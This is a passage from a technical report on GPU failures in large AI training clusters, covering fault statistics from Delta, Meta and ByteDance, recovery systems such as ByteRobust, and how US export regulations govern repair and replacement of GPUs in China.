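GPUs were the largest group but made up only 28% of the 39 cases. Memory sticks, network cards, power supplies, CPUs and optics together made up 15, and an owner can often buy such parts from other suppliers. Any operator can also keep the records needed to spot a lemon without the vendor's help.

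Kokolis and colleagues think heavier workloads may be why technicians swapped GPUs more often on the larger cluster, but they don't give the number of GPUs replaced.

### Delta: 16,642 errors and six replaced GPUs

The Delta study does give that number. It has two main versions. The first, by Cui and other researchers, covered 1,168 GPUs over 855 days, from January 2022 to May 2024. Of these, 400 were A40s (a lighter GPU without HBM), 448 were A100s, and 320 were H100s that had only just arrived.

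*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), the latest version, drops the A40s and compares 448 A100s over 895 days with 608 H100s over 146 days, up to March 2025. Each H100 is part of a GH200 module, which combines the GPU with an Nvidia CPU, so the results may not fully apply to H100s in ordinary eight-GPU servers.

The researchers extracted critical errors from the system logs and merged identical messages from the same GPU if they came within five seconds of each other. If a job failed within 20 seconds of an error, they linked the failure to that error.

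| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical errors logged | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| of which memory management unit (MMU) errors | 8,863 | 1,737 |
| of which GSP errors | 3,857 | 3 |
| of which NVLink errors | 1,922 | 0 |
| Uncorrectable memory errors | 34 | 24 |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |

The MMU translates a program's memory addresses into physical ones. It reports an error when a program tries to access an address without permission, so many MMU errors come from bugs in users' code, though faulty drivers and hardware can also cause them. MMU errors appeared in 3,299 of the 3,359 job failures that the researchers linked to GPU errors.

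All four replaced A100s had failed to boot. The two replaced H100s had uncorrectable memory errors and failed row remappings. Four replacements in about 1,100 GPU-years is 0.4% a year for the A100s, and two in about 240 is 0.8% for the H100s. With so few cases, the true rates could plausibly be from 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s, so the data don't show that H100s need replacing sooner.

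Even the top of that range is well below the 9% a year that commentators derive from the Llama 3 log, but Delta's GPUs were under less strain than those in a large training run. Average utilisation was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, and liquid cooling kept their mean temperatures at 40°C and 37°C respectively.

Delta's operators had also replaced weak parts and fixed software during testing, before the A100s entered regular service. The system had a critical error every 0.15 hours during testing, compared with every 1.4 hours afterwards. The six replacements don't include those made during testing. A buyer who cannot return defective chips would have to absorb these early losses.

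### From a flipped bit to a replacement GPU

GPU memory stores check bits alongside the data, a technique called error-correcting code (ECC). This lets the GPU correct a single wrong bit without interrupting anything. The GPU can detect two wrong bits together but cannot correct them, and the driver also treats repeated single-bit errors at the same location as uncorrectable.

After an uncorrectable error, the GPU tries to contain the damage by ending only the program that used the bad address. The driver also marks the surrounding page of memory as unusable, so the GPU can keep working for the time being. Nvidia introduced these features with Ampere, the generation of the A100.

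The lasting fix is to reset the GPU so that row remapping takes effect. According to Nvidia's *Row Remapping*, a GPU can make up to 512 remappings, which last for the rest of the chip's life, while older generations could retire only 64 pages of memory.

Remapping succeeded for 16 of the 24 uncorrectable errors on Delta's H100s and failed for the other eight. Cui and colleagues calculate that the recovery features handled 92% of the errors, counting cases in which remapping failed but containment worked. In the handled cases the GPU stayed usable, but the job usually failed. All five H100 jobs that encountered a contained memory error failed. The 92% figure is uncertain because the H100 logs contain 19 uncontained errors and only 14 contained ones, which is hard to reconcile with a containment failure rate of 8% unless one fault produced several log entries.

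The time lost varies greatly. On 6 November 2024, a double-bit error ended a job on one of the H100 servers, and the server took no new jobs for 19 hours, until the operators had let its other jobs finish and reset it. Five days later, a contained memory error ended another job on the same server, but a reboot restored it in two minutes. At Delta's average rate, a four-GPU H100 server has one uncorrectable memory error every two and a half years. Two errors in five days suggest a weak spot in the memory, although they may have been on different GPUs.

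Cui and colleagues attribute the eight failed remappings to exhausted spare rows. They argue that the limit of 512 is too low for the H100, which has the same limit as the A100 but 2.4 times as much memory. Nvidia's *RMA Policy*, however, lists three ways for remapping to fail: the GPU reaches that limit, the affected memory bank reaches its own limit of eight remapped rows, or a row that was already remapped goes bad again. The 608 GPUs had only 16 successful remappings in total, so no H100 can have come near 512 unless most of its remappings happened during earlier testing. The failures more likely came from a single bad bank or a row that failed twice, and raising the overall limit would not help in either case.

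Nvidia's field diagnostic must confirm a flagged fault before the owner is entitled to a new GPU. Nvidia expects the diagnostic's log file with the replacement request and rejects failures that occur only with ECC switched off. If the GPU passes, Nvidia considers the hardware sound and suspects the software.

The policy has separate thresholds for the L2 cache, which is made of SRAM on the GPU chip. A GPU qualifies after more than four distinct uncorrectable errors in one bank if the cache uses simple parity checks, or after more than two if it uses ECC. The cache has no spare rows to use up first.

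Anyone can read the row-remapping flag with Nvidia's standard management tools. Meta's open-source health check, *row_remap*, tests for both pending and failed remappings. An owner cut off from vendor support can use these tools to identify a bad GPU but can't exchange it.

A GPU that reports a failed remapping may still be useful. Delta's engineers replace GPUs that repeatedly report such failures, which implies that they tolerate an occasional one. An owner with no replacements could permanently take a flagged GPU out of large training jobs and use it for small ones, where a crash loses little work.

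Newer GPUs can sometimes be repaired without a new part. An Nvidia advisory describes a repair for certain GPUs of the H100's generation that programs fuses on the chip to permanently switch off a faulty HBM channel, after which the GPU works normally. The repair is done during the diagnostics that precede a return, so an owner without access to them could lose a repairable GPU. It also changes the hardware's signature, which makes drivers older than version 550.127.05 fail a security check called attestation. Blackwell GPUs attempt such a repair at the third remapping in a bank if a spare channel is available. That should make their owners less dependent on the vendor to fix memory faults, but how much less is unclear without field data on how often the repair works.

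### When the GPU System Processor hangs

GSP errors give almost no warning. On Delta's A100s, 99% of them had no other error before them. In over 99% of cases, the error recurred or left the GPU inoperable. In the remaining 15 cases, it spread to the unit that controls the GPU's clock speed and power, and then ended the job. All 31 jobs that encountered a GSP timeout failed.

The remedy is to reset the GPU or reboot the server, which takes minutes, but the operator may have to wait before starting. On 11 October 2022, a GSP on one of Delta's four-GPU A100 servers stopped responding at 8:23 a.m., and the job on that GPU failed within the same second. The server began draining at 9:08. It rebooted 23 hours later, at 8:21 the next morning, and needed no repair.

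Cui and colleagues name firmware bugs and demanding workloads as causes of GSP errors. Delta's engineers noticed that the errors were closely associated with heavy machine-learning benchmarks. Amazon's cloud business recommends switching off the GSP, which owners can do themselves, to gain stability at the expense of some performance.

Delta's H100s had three GSP errors, but would have had about 850 at the A100's rate. Cui and colleagues credit driver improvements and the closer integration of CPU and GPU in the GH200. They can't separate the two effects, but the engineers on site also observed that driver upgrades had made the GSP more stable. Together with the patch on Meta's cluster, this is good evidence that most GSP faults are software faults. Owners whose driver and firmware predate the improvements would keep having these faults.

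### Downtime and spare servers

The first version of the Delta study put the availability of a GPU server at 99.5%, or seven minutes of downtime a day. Cui and colleagues estimated that an operator would need 5% to 20% more GPUs than a job uses to keep it running through failures.

The latest version gives 99.4% for A100 servers and 99.3% for H100 servers. For A100s, the calculation uses 154 hours between errors on a server and an average of 0.88 hours to return it to service:

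154 / (154 + 0.88) ≈ 99.4%

H100 servers went 292 hours between errors but took 2.2 hours to return to service. For both types of server, Cui and colleagues assume that every critical error takes the server out of service. They call this assumption conservative, and it probably overstates the downtime considerably, because most of the errors were MMU errors, which often require only a job restart. They also report that Delta lost 5,700 server-hours to GPU downtime. If that total covers both types of server for the whole study, it is 0.2% of about 2.8 million server-hours, and availability was 99.8%.

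The estimate of how many spare GPUs are needed also fell. In a simulation of a month-long job on 608 H100s, Cui and colleagues found that 31 spare GPUs, or 5% more, would keep the job available 99.9% of the time. If servers recovered in five minutes instead of 2.2 hours, 2% would be enough.

These spares temporarily replace servers that will soon return. At Delta's replacement rate for H100s, an owner of 608 GPUs would permanently lose about five a year. Without replacements, a reserve of 31 would run out in about six years, and much sooner at a higher failure rate. At first, slow recovery would keep more GPUs out of service at any one time than permanent failures would.

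### Why the two operators rank memory differently

Cui and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that the mean time between errors was over 30 times longer for GPU memory than for the rest of the GPU hardware. But in Meta's H100 jobs, HBM was the second-largest cause of interruptions during the Llama 3 run and the largest in the later job that Salpekar and colleagues describe.

One reason is that the GPUs had different memory. The first version mainly analysed A40s and A100s. Delta's A100s have 40 gigabytes of HBM2e, while its H100s have 96 gigabytes of HBM3. An A100 had an uncorrectable memory error every 283,271 hours (32 years) on average, and an H100 every 88,768 hours (ten years). Most of this difference is due to the larger memory. Per gigabyte, the H100's interval was only about a quarter shorter, which could be chance, since the two groups had only 34 and 24 errors.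 Cui and colleagues suggest that lower signal voltages may also contribute, along with more memory stacks, which make it harder to remove heat, but they did not test this.

The studies also counted different things. Delta's A100s logged 113 GSP errors for every uncorrectable memory error, but the ratio among failed jobs was only about six to one, with 31 A100 jobs failing with a GSP timeout and five with a contained memory error. A hung GPU probably keeps logging errors after its job has died, and some errors occurred on GPUs that no job was using. Meta counted only faults that interrupted a single job running on all of its GPUs.

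Delta's GPU hardware category also includes MMU errors, many of which are users' programming mistakes. Excluding MMU errors, the H100s had three hardware errors and 24 memory errors, so memory errors outnumber hardware errors on Delta too.

The job failure rates agree even more closely. Between five and 15 H100 jobs on Delta failed with memory errors, depending on how many had more than one type. That is two to six per 100 GPU-years, which includes Meta's rates of 3.0 for the Llama 3 run and 2.4 for the later job. Memory is therefore the GPU fault for H100 owners to plan for, and it is also the one most likely to require a new part.

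### Sorting faults by remedy

An error code alone is often not enough to identify the right remedy. Nvidia's *Xid Errors* says an Xid message can indicate a fault in the hardware, Nvidia's own software or the user's program. For Xid 31, the MMU error, Nvidia's triage guide advises owners to contact the hardware vendor, while *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026), a paper on restarting AI services after GPU faults, treats the same code as a reason to restart the software. User code often causes MMU errors, so it makes sense to restart first and contact the vendor only if the error recurs on the same GPU with different programs.

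Nvidia has made its guidance more precise. *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* tells operators to match whole combinations of codes, including codes that must be absent, before choosing an action such as restarting the application, resetting the GPU or contacting support.

Xid 79, which means that the server can no longer reach the GPU, is especially ambiguous. The chip may be dead, or it may have a poor electrical contact, which can result from repeated heating and cooling. In Dell's XE9680, an eight-GPU server, GPUs disappeared because of errors in the retimers, chips that refresh the signal on the PCIe connection. Some came back after a full power cycle, and the fault could move from slot to slot. Dell released an update to address the fault. Without it, an owner who assumed that Xid 79 meant a dead chip might have written off working GPUs.

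Moving a suspect GPU to another slot or server helps tell these cases apart. If the fault stays with the original slot or server, the problem is in the server. If it follows the GPU, the owner needs a replacement or a bench repair, which independent workshops can sometimes provide.

The table gives the usual remedies for each fault, starting with the faults that are easiest to handle without a vendor. If a fault has more than one remedy, the operator would normally try them from left to right.

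| Fault | Reset or restart | Software fix | New part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid memory access (Xid 31) | Restart the job | Correct the program or update the driver | Only if diagnostics find a hardware fault |
| Uncorrectable memory error with a spare row available (Xid 48, 63, 94) | Reset the GPU to complete the remapping | None needed | None needed |
| Uncontained memory error (Xid 95) | Reset the GPU or reboot | None known | GPU, if remapping fails |
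| GSP timeout or error (Xid 119, 120) | Reset the GPU or reboot | Patch the driver or switch off the GSP | Rarely |
| NVLink error (Xid 74) | Reset the GPU or reboot | Update the driver or firmware | Connector, baseboard or GPU, if the error persists |
| GPU unreachable (Xid 79) | Reboot or cut the power, then reseat the GPU | Update the server's firmware | GPU or a server board, if the fault persists |
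| Faulty memory stick, network card or power supply | Rarely lasting | None | The part itself, often from another supplier |
| Failed row remapping (Xid 64) | Reset clears the error but may not cure the fault | HBM channel repair on some GPUs | GPU, once the field diagnostic confirms the fault |
| Repeated uncorrectable errors in the L2 cache | No lasting cure | None | GPU, above Nvidia's thresholds |
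| GPU fails to boot | No effect if the chip is dead | None | GPU |

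## How ByteDance keeps training runs going through failures

Finding the right fix for a fault can take days, and a large job that waits for it wastes thousands of GPU-hours. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, removes suspect machines before diagnosing them. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's system, ByteRobust, and the failures it handled on a platform with more than 200,000 GPUs.

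In September 2023, ByteDance's largest training cluster had more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs of the A100's generation, according to *MegaScale* (2024), and the company was building clusters with the newer Hopper generation. The long training jobs in Wan and colleagues' paper ran on Hopper GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory, which could have been either H100s or H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China until the US restricted it too in October 2023. The recovery tests used the L20, a 48-gigabyte card that Nvidia designed for China under the stricter rules.

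Wan and colleagues don't say where these machines are or whether they are under warranty, so ByteDance may never have lost vendor support. *ByteScale* (2025) reports tests on more than 12,000 of the company's GPUs but doesn't name the type of chip, citing confidentiality.

### Three months of incidents

Over three months, the platform ran 778,135 training jobs for language models and recorded these incidents:

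| Symptom | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA error | 19,968 | 36.1% |
| Manual restart to change code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |
| CPU overload | 6,095 | 11.0% |
| Server out of memory | 5,567 | 10.1% |
| Job hang | 5,506 | 9.9% |
| Insufficient disk space | 2,755 | 5.0% |
| File system error | 2,280 | 4.1% |
| InfiniBand error | 1,599 | 2.9% |
| Container error | 781 | 1.4% |
| Slowdown | 442 | 0.8% |
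| Operating system crash | 203 | 0.4% |
| GPU memory error | 188 | 0.3% |
| Invalid number in the results | 148 | 0.3% |
| Failure of an outside service | 128 | 0.2% |
| GPU unavailable | 76 | 0.1% |
| Faulty storage drive | 47 | 0.1% |

Wan and colleagues report 38,236 explicit failures, which come with an error message or exit code, and 5,948 implicit ones, such as hangs. The rows of their table add up to slightly more, 39,687 explicit and 6,096 implicit failures. The extra implicit failures are exactly the 148 incidents with invalid numbers. The explicit totals differ by less than 4%, for no obvious reason.

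CUDA is Nvidia's platform for running programs on its GPUs. A CUDA error means that such a program failed, and either bad hardware or a bug can cause it. Wan and colleagues studied the causes of one typical CUDA error, illegal memory access, in a month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Users' code caused 41 of the 62 incidents. Infrastructure problems, which include faulty software as well as faulty chips, caused the other 21.

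A rough calculation also shows that most CUDA errors can't come from GPUs dying. If all 200,000 GPUs had trained models for the whole three months, they would have run for 50,000 GPU-years, with 40 CUDA errors per 100 GPU-years. If each error meant a dead GPU, ByteDance would be losing 40% of its GPUs a year, and a larger share if fewer were in use.

GPU memory errors and unavailable GPUs together account for only 264 incidents, or 0.5 per 100 GPU-years, again assuming that 200,000 GPUs were training models. That rate is probably too low for hardware faults, because Meta's two H100 jobs had 2.4 to 3.0 interruptions per 100 GPU-years from HBM alone. Either far fewer GPUs than that were training models, or some of ByteDance's memory faults were recorded as CUDA errors.

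The share of faults attributed to hardware depends heavily on how incidents are labelled. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven months of ByteDance faults from 2023 and attributed 38.9% of them to memory errors detected by ECC and 14.6% to CUDA execution errors. Memory is unlikely to have become a hundred times more reliable since then. ByteDance's newer record sorts incidents by symptom and includes everyday problems such as full disks, which make hardware faults a smaller share of the total.

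### From alarm to removal

ByteRobust continuously inspects every machine without loading the GPUs. It can detect an operating system fault within two seconds, a lost or overheating GPU within ten, and most network faults within thirty. It also reads each GPU's row-remapping status and Xid messages. Without these inspections, most such faults would go unnoticed until the training software timed out after about ten minutes.

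If an alarm clearly points to one machine, for example because a GPU has disappeared, ByteRobust stops the job and removes the machine without further tests. For network faults it waits for repeated alerts, typically two within five minutes, because links often recover by themselves.

If a job crashes and no machine is clearly at fault, ByteRobust goes through these steps until the job runs again:

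1. It runs diagnostics suited to the error. For a communication error, these include Nvidia's Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD) for the GPUs and tests of the connections within and between machines. It removes any machine that fails.
2. If all machines pass, it assumes that the fault was temporary and restarts the job.
3. If the job fails again, it undoes recent changes to the training code.
4. If that doesn't help either, it replays a smaller version of the job on groups of machines to find the faulty one.

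The last step needs only two rounds. For example, ByteRobust first divides 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, into six groups of four neighbours. In the second round, it groups machines whose numbers have the same remainder when divided by six. If the group with machines 12 to 15 fails in the first round and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails in the second, the faulty machine is 13, the only one in both groups. This assumes that only one machine is faulty, which ByteDance has found is usually the case.

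In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, immediately removing hardware resolved 32.5% of failures, a simple restart resolved 22.7%, and undoing code changes resolved 9.2%. Only 1.2% needed the replay. Restarting and undoing code changes, which use up no hardware, together resolved almost as many failures as immediate removal.

Hangs are harder to diagnose because the job produces no error message. ByteRobust collects a stack trace from each training process, which lists the functions it is running. Healthy machines in a synchronous job should mostly be at the same point in the code, so ByteRobust groups identical traces and treats the largest groups as healthy. Deng and colleagues' older tool used the same principle but compared measurements such as processor use and network traffic.

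In an example with 16 machines, 12 of the machines had finished their calculations and moved on to combining results. Machine 15 had stalled, machine 14 was stuck sending data, and machines 12 and 13 were stuck receiving it. These four formed a pipeline, a group of machines that each hold some of the layers of one copy of the model. ByteRobust removes the whole pipeline instead of working out which machine caused the stall. If a job slows down without stopping, ByteRobust compares traces five times at ten-second intervals and removes the group with the most outliers.

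This method removes many healthy machines. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, a pipeline can contain eight machines, and usually only one or two of them are faulty. After one hang, ByteRobust removed six machines, and background tests took several days to show that two of them had defective GPU cores.

### Warm standbys and checkpoints

ByteDance keeps warm standbys so it can replace removed machines quickly. These machines have passed self-checks, have the software installed, and sleep at low power until a job needs them. When ByteRobust uses one, it starts preparing another.

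ByteDance keeps enough standby machines to cover simultaneous failures 99% of the time, assuming that machines fail independently. In the tests on L20 machines with 16 GPUs each, this meant two standbys for 128 or 256 machines, three for 512 and four for 1,024. A rate of about 1.2 failures per 1,000 machines a day would produce all four numbers, if the calculation covers one day. Wan and colleagues don't say how many standbys the 9,600-GPU jobs had.

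When a pipeline of eight machines has to be replaced, four standbys are too few, so ByteRobust has to request the missing machines from the rest of the platform and prepare them before the job can restart. Even so, restarts in the tests were up to 11 times faster on average than resubmitting the whole job.

Removing a whole pipeline could also destroy the latest checkpoint if all copies of some part were on those machines. ByteRobust therefore backs up each GPU's share of the checkpoint on a machine outside every group that GPU belongs to. It can save a checkpoint after every training step, mostly while the network would otherwise be idle. Each save delayed training by at most 0.04 seconds in the tests, compared with 7 to 13 seconds for a common method. After a failure, the job repeats about one step, rather than the half hour of work it would lose with hourly checkpoints.

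### Two production jobs on 9,600 GPUs

ByteDance used the system to train two of its own models, one over three months and one over a month. Effective training time levelled off at up to 97%. ByteRobust resolved the incidents in the two jobs as follows:

| Action | Three-month job | One-month job |
|---|---|---|
| Removed machines after automatic checks | 128 | 71 |
| Removed a group after comparing stack traces | 15 | 9 |
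| Undid code changes | 12 | 14 |
| Applied planned changes to code or data | 20 | 31 |

If the three-month job lost 3% of its time to these 175 incidents, they averaged about 22 minutes each. Excluding the planned changes, the job had 1.4 incidents per 1,000 machine-days, compared with 2.3 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. ByteDance's true rate may be higher, since the table has no row for failures that a simple restart resolved.

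Failures became more frequent late in both jobs. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to new code for training on long texts and partly to the length of the jobs, which they say made the cluster more vulnerable.

For an owner who can't get replacements, the number of removals matters more than the 97%. Suppose that each automatic check in the three-month job removed one machine and each comparison of stack traces removed a pipeline of eight:

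128 + 15 × 8 = 248 removals

Over three months, ByteRobust's removals amounted to 21% of the job's 1,200 machines, though it may have removed some machines more than once. Many of the removed machines were probably healthy and could return after testing. Wan and colleagues don't report how many returned or how many GPUs ByteDance replaced.

ByteDance could draw on a very large platform while it tested the suspect machines it had removed. An owner cut off by sanctions or export controls, with only one cluster, would have to return the healthy machines to service quickly, or remove fewer suspect machines at a time and accept longer stoppages. Meta's replica-level recovery also needs working spares.

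An owner with good engineers could build much of this without the vendor. ByteRobust's main components total about 40,000 lines of code. ByteDance also wrote some of the hardware tests itself, including one that resembles Meta's repeated-training test but needs only one training step. Such software reduces downtime and identifies bad machines, but it can't repair them. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering AI services after hardware failures, cites IBM's experience of 2% to 5% of its hardware failing each month, with many of the failures requiring vendor repair.

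### Faults that a reboot can hide

Silent data corruption is the hardest fault to trace to a specific machine. In ByteDance's clusters, EUD found only about 70% of such faults. EUD also once removed a limit on the GPUs' clock speed, after which training slowed down.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) presents a check for calculation errors that runs during training at ByteDance. It relies partly on the fact that adding up each row of the matrix product AB gives the same numbers as adding up each row of B and then multiplying A by those sums. If the two results differ by more than the expected rounding error, the software repeats the suspicious calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It also compares the results of calculations that training already performs twice to save memory.

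The check found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three caused visible failures, and the other 15 could have damaged the model without anyone noticing.

All the faults recurred on the same GPUs, so they were lasting hardware faults. The engineers rebooted one GPU that had failed its memory diagnostics. It then passed every test, but the fault returned a month later. An owner without replacements may be tempted to keep using such a GPU after a successful reboot.

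At 13 faulty GPUs in 4,000 GPU-years, an owner would lose about 0.3% of its GPUs a year to silent corruption. Lei and colleagues don't name the GPU model, so the rate may not apply to Nvidia's chips. They retested eight of the affected machines with the vendor's diagnostics, which identified only two. The sample is biased against the diagnostics, because all eight machines had passed stress tests before they entered the cluster.

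### Reports from other Chinese operators

Other Chinese companies have published less about their failures. *EROICA* (2026) reports that Alibaba has spent a year and a half running a service that finds the causes of slow training on about 100,000 GPUs, with a success rate of 97.5%. In their slides on the system, Guan, Yin and colleagues (2026) attribute 11.1% of performance problems over nine months to GPUs, 14.8% to networks and 18.5% to other hardware. These percentages would fit a sample of only 27 cases, and a GPU that slows a job may still be repairable.

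The delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat-Flash model on tens of thousands of accelerators within 30 days. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) reports 98.48% availability but doesn't name the chips. Availability may include time that effective training time excludes, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that Meituan did better than ByteDance.

In reinforcement learning, some GPUs generate answers while others use those answers to adjust the model. ByteRobust's weakness here is that it restarts everything if one machine fails. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that restarts only the affected part and lets GPUs that were generating answers take over from failed training machines. In a test on 256 GPUs with an artificial fault in every tenth step, effective training time was over 80%, compared with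 60% for ByteRobust. Borrowing GPUs reduces the need for idle standbys but slows answer generation.

The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), from the phone maker Vivo, claims 99% effective training time on a cluster of thousands of GPUs. Vivo's engineers found that machines that had failed were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and they exclude these machines from large jobs. An owner who depends on repaired machines may have to use them for smaller jobs, where another failure would stop fewer GPUs.

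## What US export law lets a vendor repair, replace or update

The Export Administration Regulations mainly determine whether Nvidia or a server maker may repair or replace a cut-off owner's GPU. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. They apply to American goods, software and technical knowledge, and to many foreign products that depend on American technology, so they normally cover a GPU made in Taiwan.

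Exporters need no licence unless the regulations specifically require one, according to BIS's *General Prohibitions*. A vendor can therefore ship most ordinary parts, such as fans and power supplies, without a licence to a Chinese company that is on no US list and runs a modest cluster. The restrictions apply to the GPUs, the boards and servers that contain them, and some of their software.

### The exceptions for servicing

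In October 2022, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the agency's first general licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to China. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the performance limits, which extended the requirement to chips such as the H800, and listed the categories of servers and other products that need a licence because they contain such chips.

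A licence exception lets exporters ship a product without applying for a licence. *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor*, a summary of the 2022 rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, called the exceptions for the new chip categories "next to non-existent", but the few it named included one for repairs and replacements (RPL) and one for software updates (TSU).

A vendor can still use both exceptions for advanced chips in China if it meets their conditions, above all that the chips arrived there lawfully. eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, from the US government's online edition of its regulations, lists the exceptions exporters may use for restricted chips going to China. The July 2026 text includes RPL and two parts of TSU, one for repair knowledge and one for bug fixes. The same list applies to HBM sold separately. It also applies to companies headquartered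 in China, wherever they operate, as BIS (2024) clarified.

### Replacing a lawfully exported GPU

eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* has separate conditions for parts and for whole products. A vendor may send a part only for the immediate repair of a lawfully exported product, one new part for each old one. It must have made the original export itself or have confirmed that the export was authorised, so an owner's genuine invoices matter. The old part has to be destroyed or sent back.

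The definition of a part includes a circuit board with components mounted on it, which describes an SXM5 GPU module well. A complete eight-GPU baseboard may not qualify, because the definition excludes major subsystems made up of several such boards.

License Exception RPL doesn't allow a replacement to improve the product's performance or capability. A vendor can't use it to replace a broken A100 with an H100, so the exception will be of little use to A100 owners once supplies of the A100 run out.

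RPL also excludes parts the owner would store for future use, except to refill a stock of spares authorised with the original export. An owner who depends on RPL therefore can't build a reserve like ByteDance's and could get a new GPU only after an old one failed.

The conditions for replacing whole products are harder to meet than those for parts. The vendor must replace the product free of charge and may not replace one that has worn out from normal use. The original must also have been exported "under a license or authorization granted by BIS". An A100 bought in 2021 may not meet this condition, because exporters generally needed no licence to send one to China then. TSU's provision on repair knowledge expressly includes exports that needed no licence, but this condition doesn't mention them. The conditions for parts require only that the original export was lawful, and they allow the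 replacement of worn parts, so they are the safer basis for replacing GPUs in older servers.

The owner can also send a defective GPU abroad for repair. The vendor may fit new parts and send it back, as long as the repair doesn't improve the GPU's performance.

### Bug fixes, drivers and advice

The eCFR's *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* lets a vendor give an owner, including through staff training, the minimum knowledge needed to install, operate, maintain or repair a lawfully exported product. An engineer could explain how to diagnose a GPU that is no longer detected over PCIe, but not how to design or manufacture one.

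A vendor may also send bug fixes for lawfully exported software, but only to the company that originally received the software and only if the fixes add no functions. A driver patch like the one that fixed the GSP timeouts on Meta's cluster would qualify only if it came without new features. Someone who buys a server second-hand might not be eligible even for that patch, since the vendor sent the original software to the previous owner.

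The rules for public driver downloads are less clear. Licence exception TSU has a provision for mass-market software, but that provision is not among the exceptions allowed for restricted chips. This matters only if the driver falls into a restricted software category; otherwise, the vendor may not need a licence to supply an unlisted Chinese buyer. The regulations also exempt most published software, but a free driver may not count as published if its terms restrict copying.

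### Clusters that count as supercomputers

Owners of large clusters face an additional restriction. BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence for certain chips and computer parts if the exporter knows they will be used to maintain or repair a supercomputer in China. No licence exception overcomes this requirement, and BIS generally reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

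According to JD Supra, a supercomputer is a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in double precision, or 200 in single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is enough space for several hundred racks. Nvidia rates the H100 module at up to 67 teraflops in double precision, so the threshold is about

100,000 teraflops / 67 teraflops ≈ 1,500 GPUs

The threshold is about 5,100 chips for the A100, which Nvidia rates at up to 19.5 teraflops. ByteDance's cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs of the A100's generation would exceed that if it were in China and compact enough.

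The restriction covers ordinary processors, many computer components and chips with encryption functions, but not 3A090, the basic category for advanced AI chips. A vendor might therefore need a licence to supply an ordinary processor for a large cluster but not to replace one of its GPUs. But some products with encryption functions also exceed the limits for advanced chips, as BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) notes, and a vendor can't use RPL to replace a GPU that falls into one of the encryption categories.

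Software and technical knowledge are not on the list. A vendor may find it easier to supply a large cluster with a bug fix or advice than with hardware.

### Can Nvidia legally repair chips in China?

License Exception RPL lets Nvidia replace a failed A100 module in a server that a Chinese company bought before the ban, provided that the company is not on a US list and the cluster is not too large. Reuters's statement, published by BNN Bloomberg, that Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China is therefore too broad as a general description of the law.

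The statement is right for smuggled chips, the main subject of the report, and so for nearly all H100s in China.

Nvidia may also choose not to use RPL where it applies. The exception doesn't oblige a vendor to help, and Nvidia would have to check each server's history and bear the risk of a mistake. Under the general restrictions on licence exceptions, BIS can suspend or revoke any of them without notice, so a Chinese owner can't count on having RPL for the life of a cluster.

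### Smuggled chips and General Prohibition 10

Under General Prohibition 10, a person who knows that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with an item may not buy, sell, use, store, transport or "otherwise service" that item, in whole or in part. According to Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of a violation. A vendor can't avoid the rule by not asking where an obviously suspicious H100 came from.

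No licence exception overrides General Prohibition 10, and RPL and TSU would not apply to smuggled chips anyway because both require a lawful original export. BIS can waive the prohibition. Lichtenbaum, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, describes waivers as a route for companies that discover they have exported something unlawfully and report it. Nvidia would presumably have little chance of getting a waiver to support a smuggler's customer.

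A resale can also make a lawfully imported GPU ineligible for service. The licence requirement covers transfers within China, including a change of end user. If a Chinese company legally bought an A100 from Nvidia in 2021 and sold it to another Chinese company in 2024 without a licence, the resale was a violation, and a vendor that knew about it could not service the GPU.

Driver downloads are again an uncertain case. Nvidia doesn't normally know which GPU an anonymous download is for, so it may lack the knowledge that General Prohibition 10 requires. A support request with a serial number could give it that knowledge.

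Formally, the prohibition also applies to the owner and an independent repairer in China, although buying and repairing Nvidia GPUs are legal under Chinese law, according to BNN Bloomberg.

### Owners under sanctions or embargo

Some owners face restrictions because of who they are. The US Entity List names organisations that face extra export restrictions. If a Chinese company is on it, licence exceptions are available only where the list's rules allow them. A listed company that bought its A100s lawfully may therefore be unable to get the replacement that an unlisted company could receive under RPL. Its suppliers may also need licences for parts that are otherwise unrestricted. A denial order bars a person from receiving US exports, and no licence exceptions apply.

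For embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, and for Russia, which is under separate bans, a vendor can use only the exceptions listed in the US rules for that country. US Treasury sanctions may prohibit a transaction even if BIS would allow it.

The table compares the three kinds of owner. The first column assumes an unlisted owner in China whose cluster is too small to be a supercomputer.

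| Help from the vendor | Lawfully exported chip | Smuggled chip | Owner on a US list or under embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement GPU | Allowed one for one under RPL | Prohibited without a waiver | Usually needs a licence |
| Ordinary spare part | Usually needs no licence | Prohibited for a smuggled server; disputed for a lawful server with smuggled GPUs | Often needs a licence |
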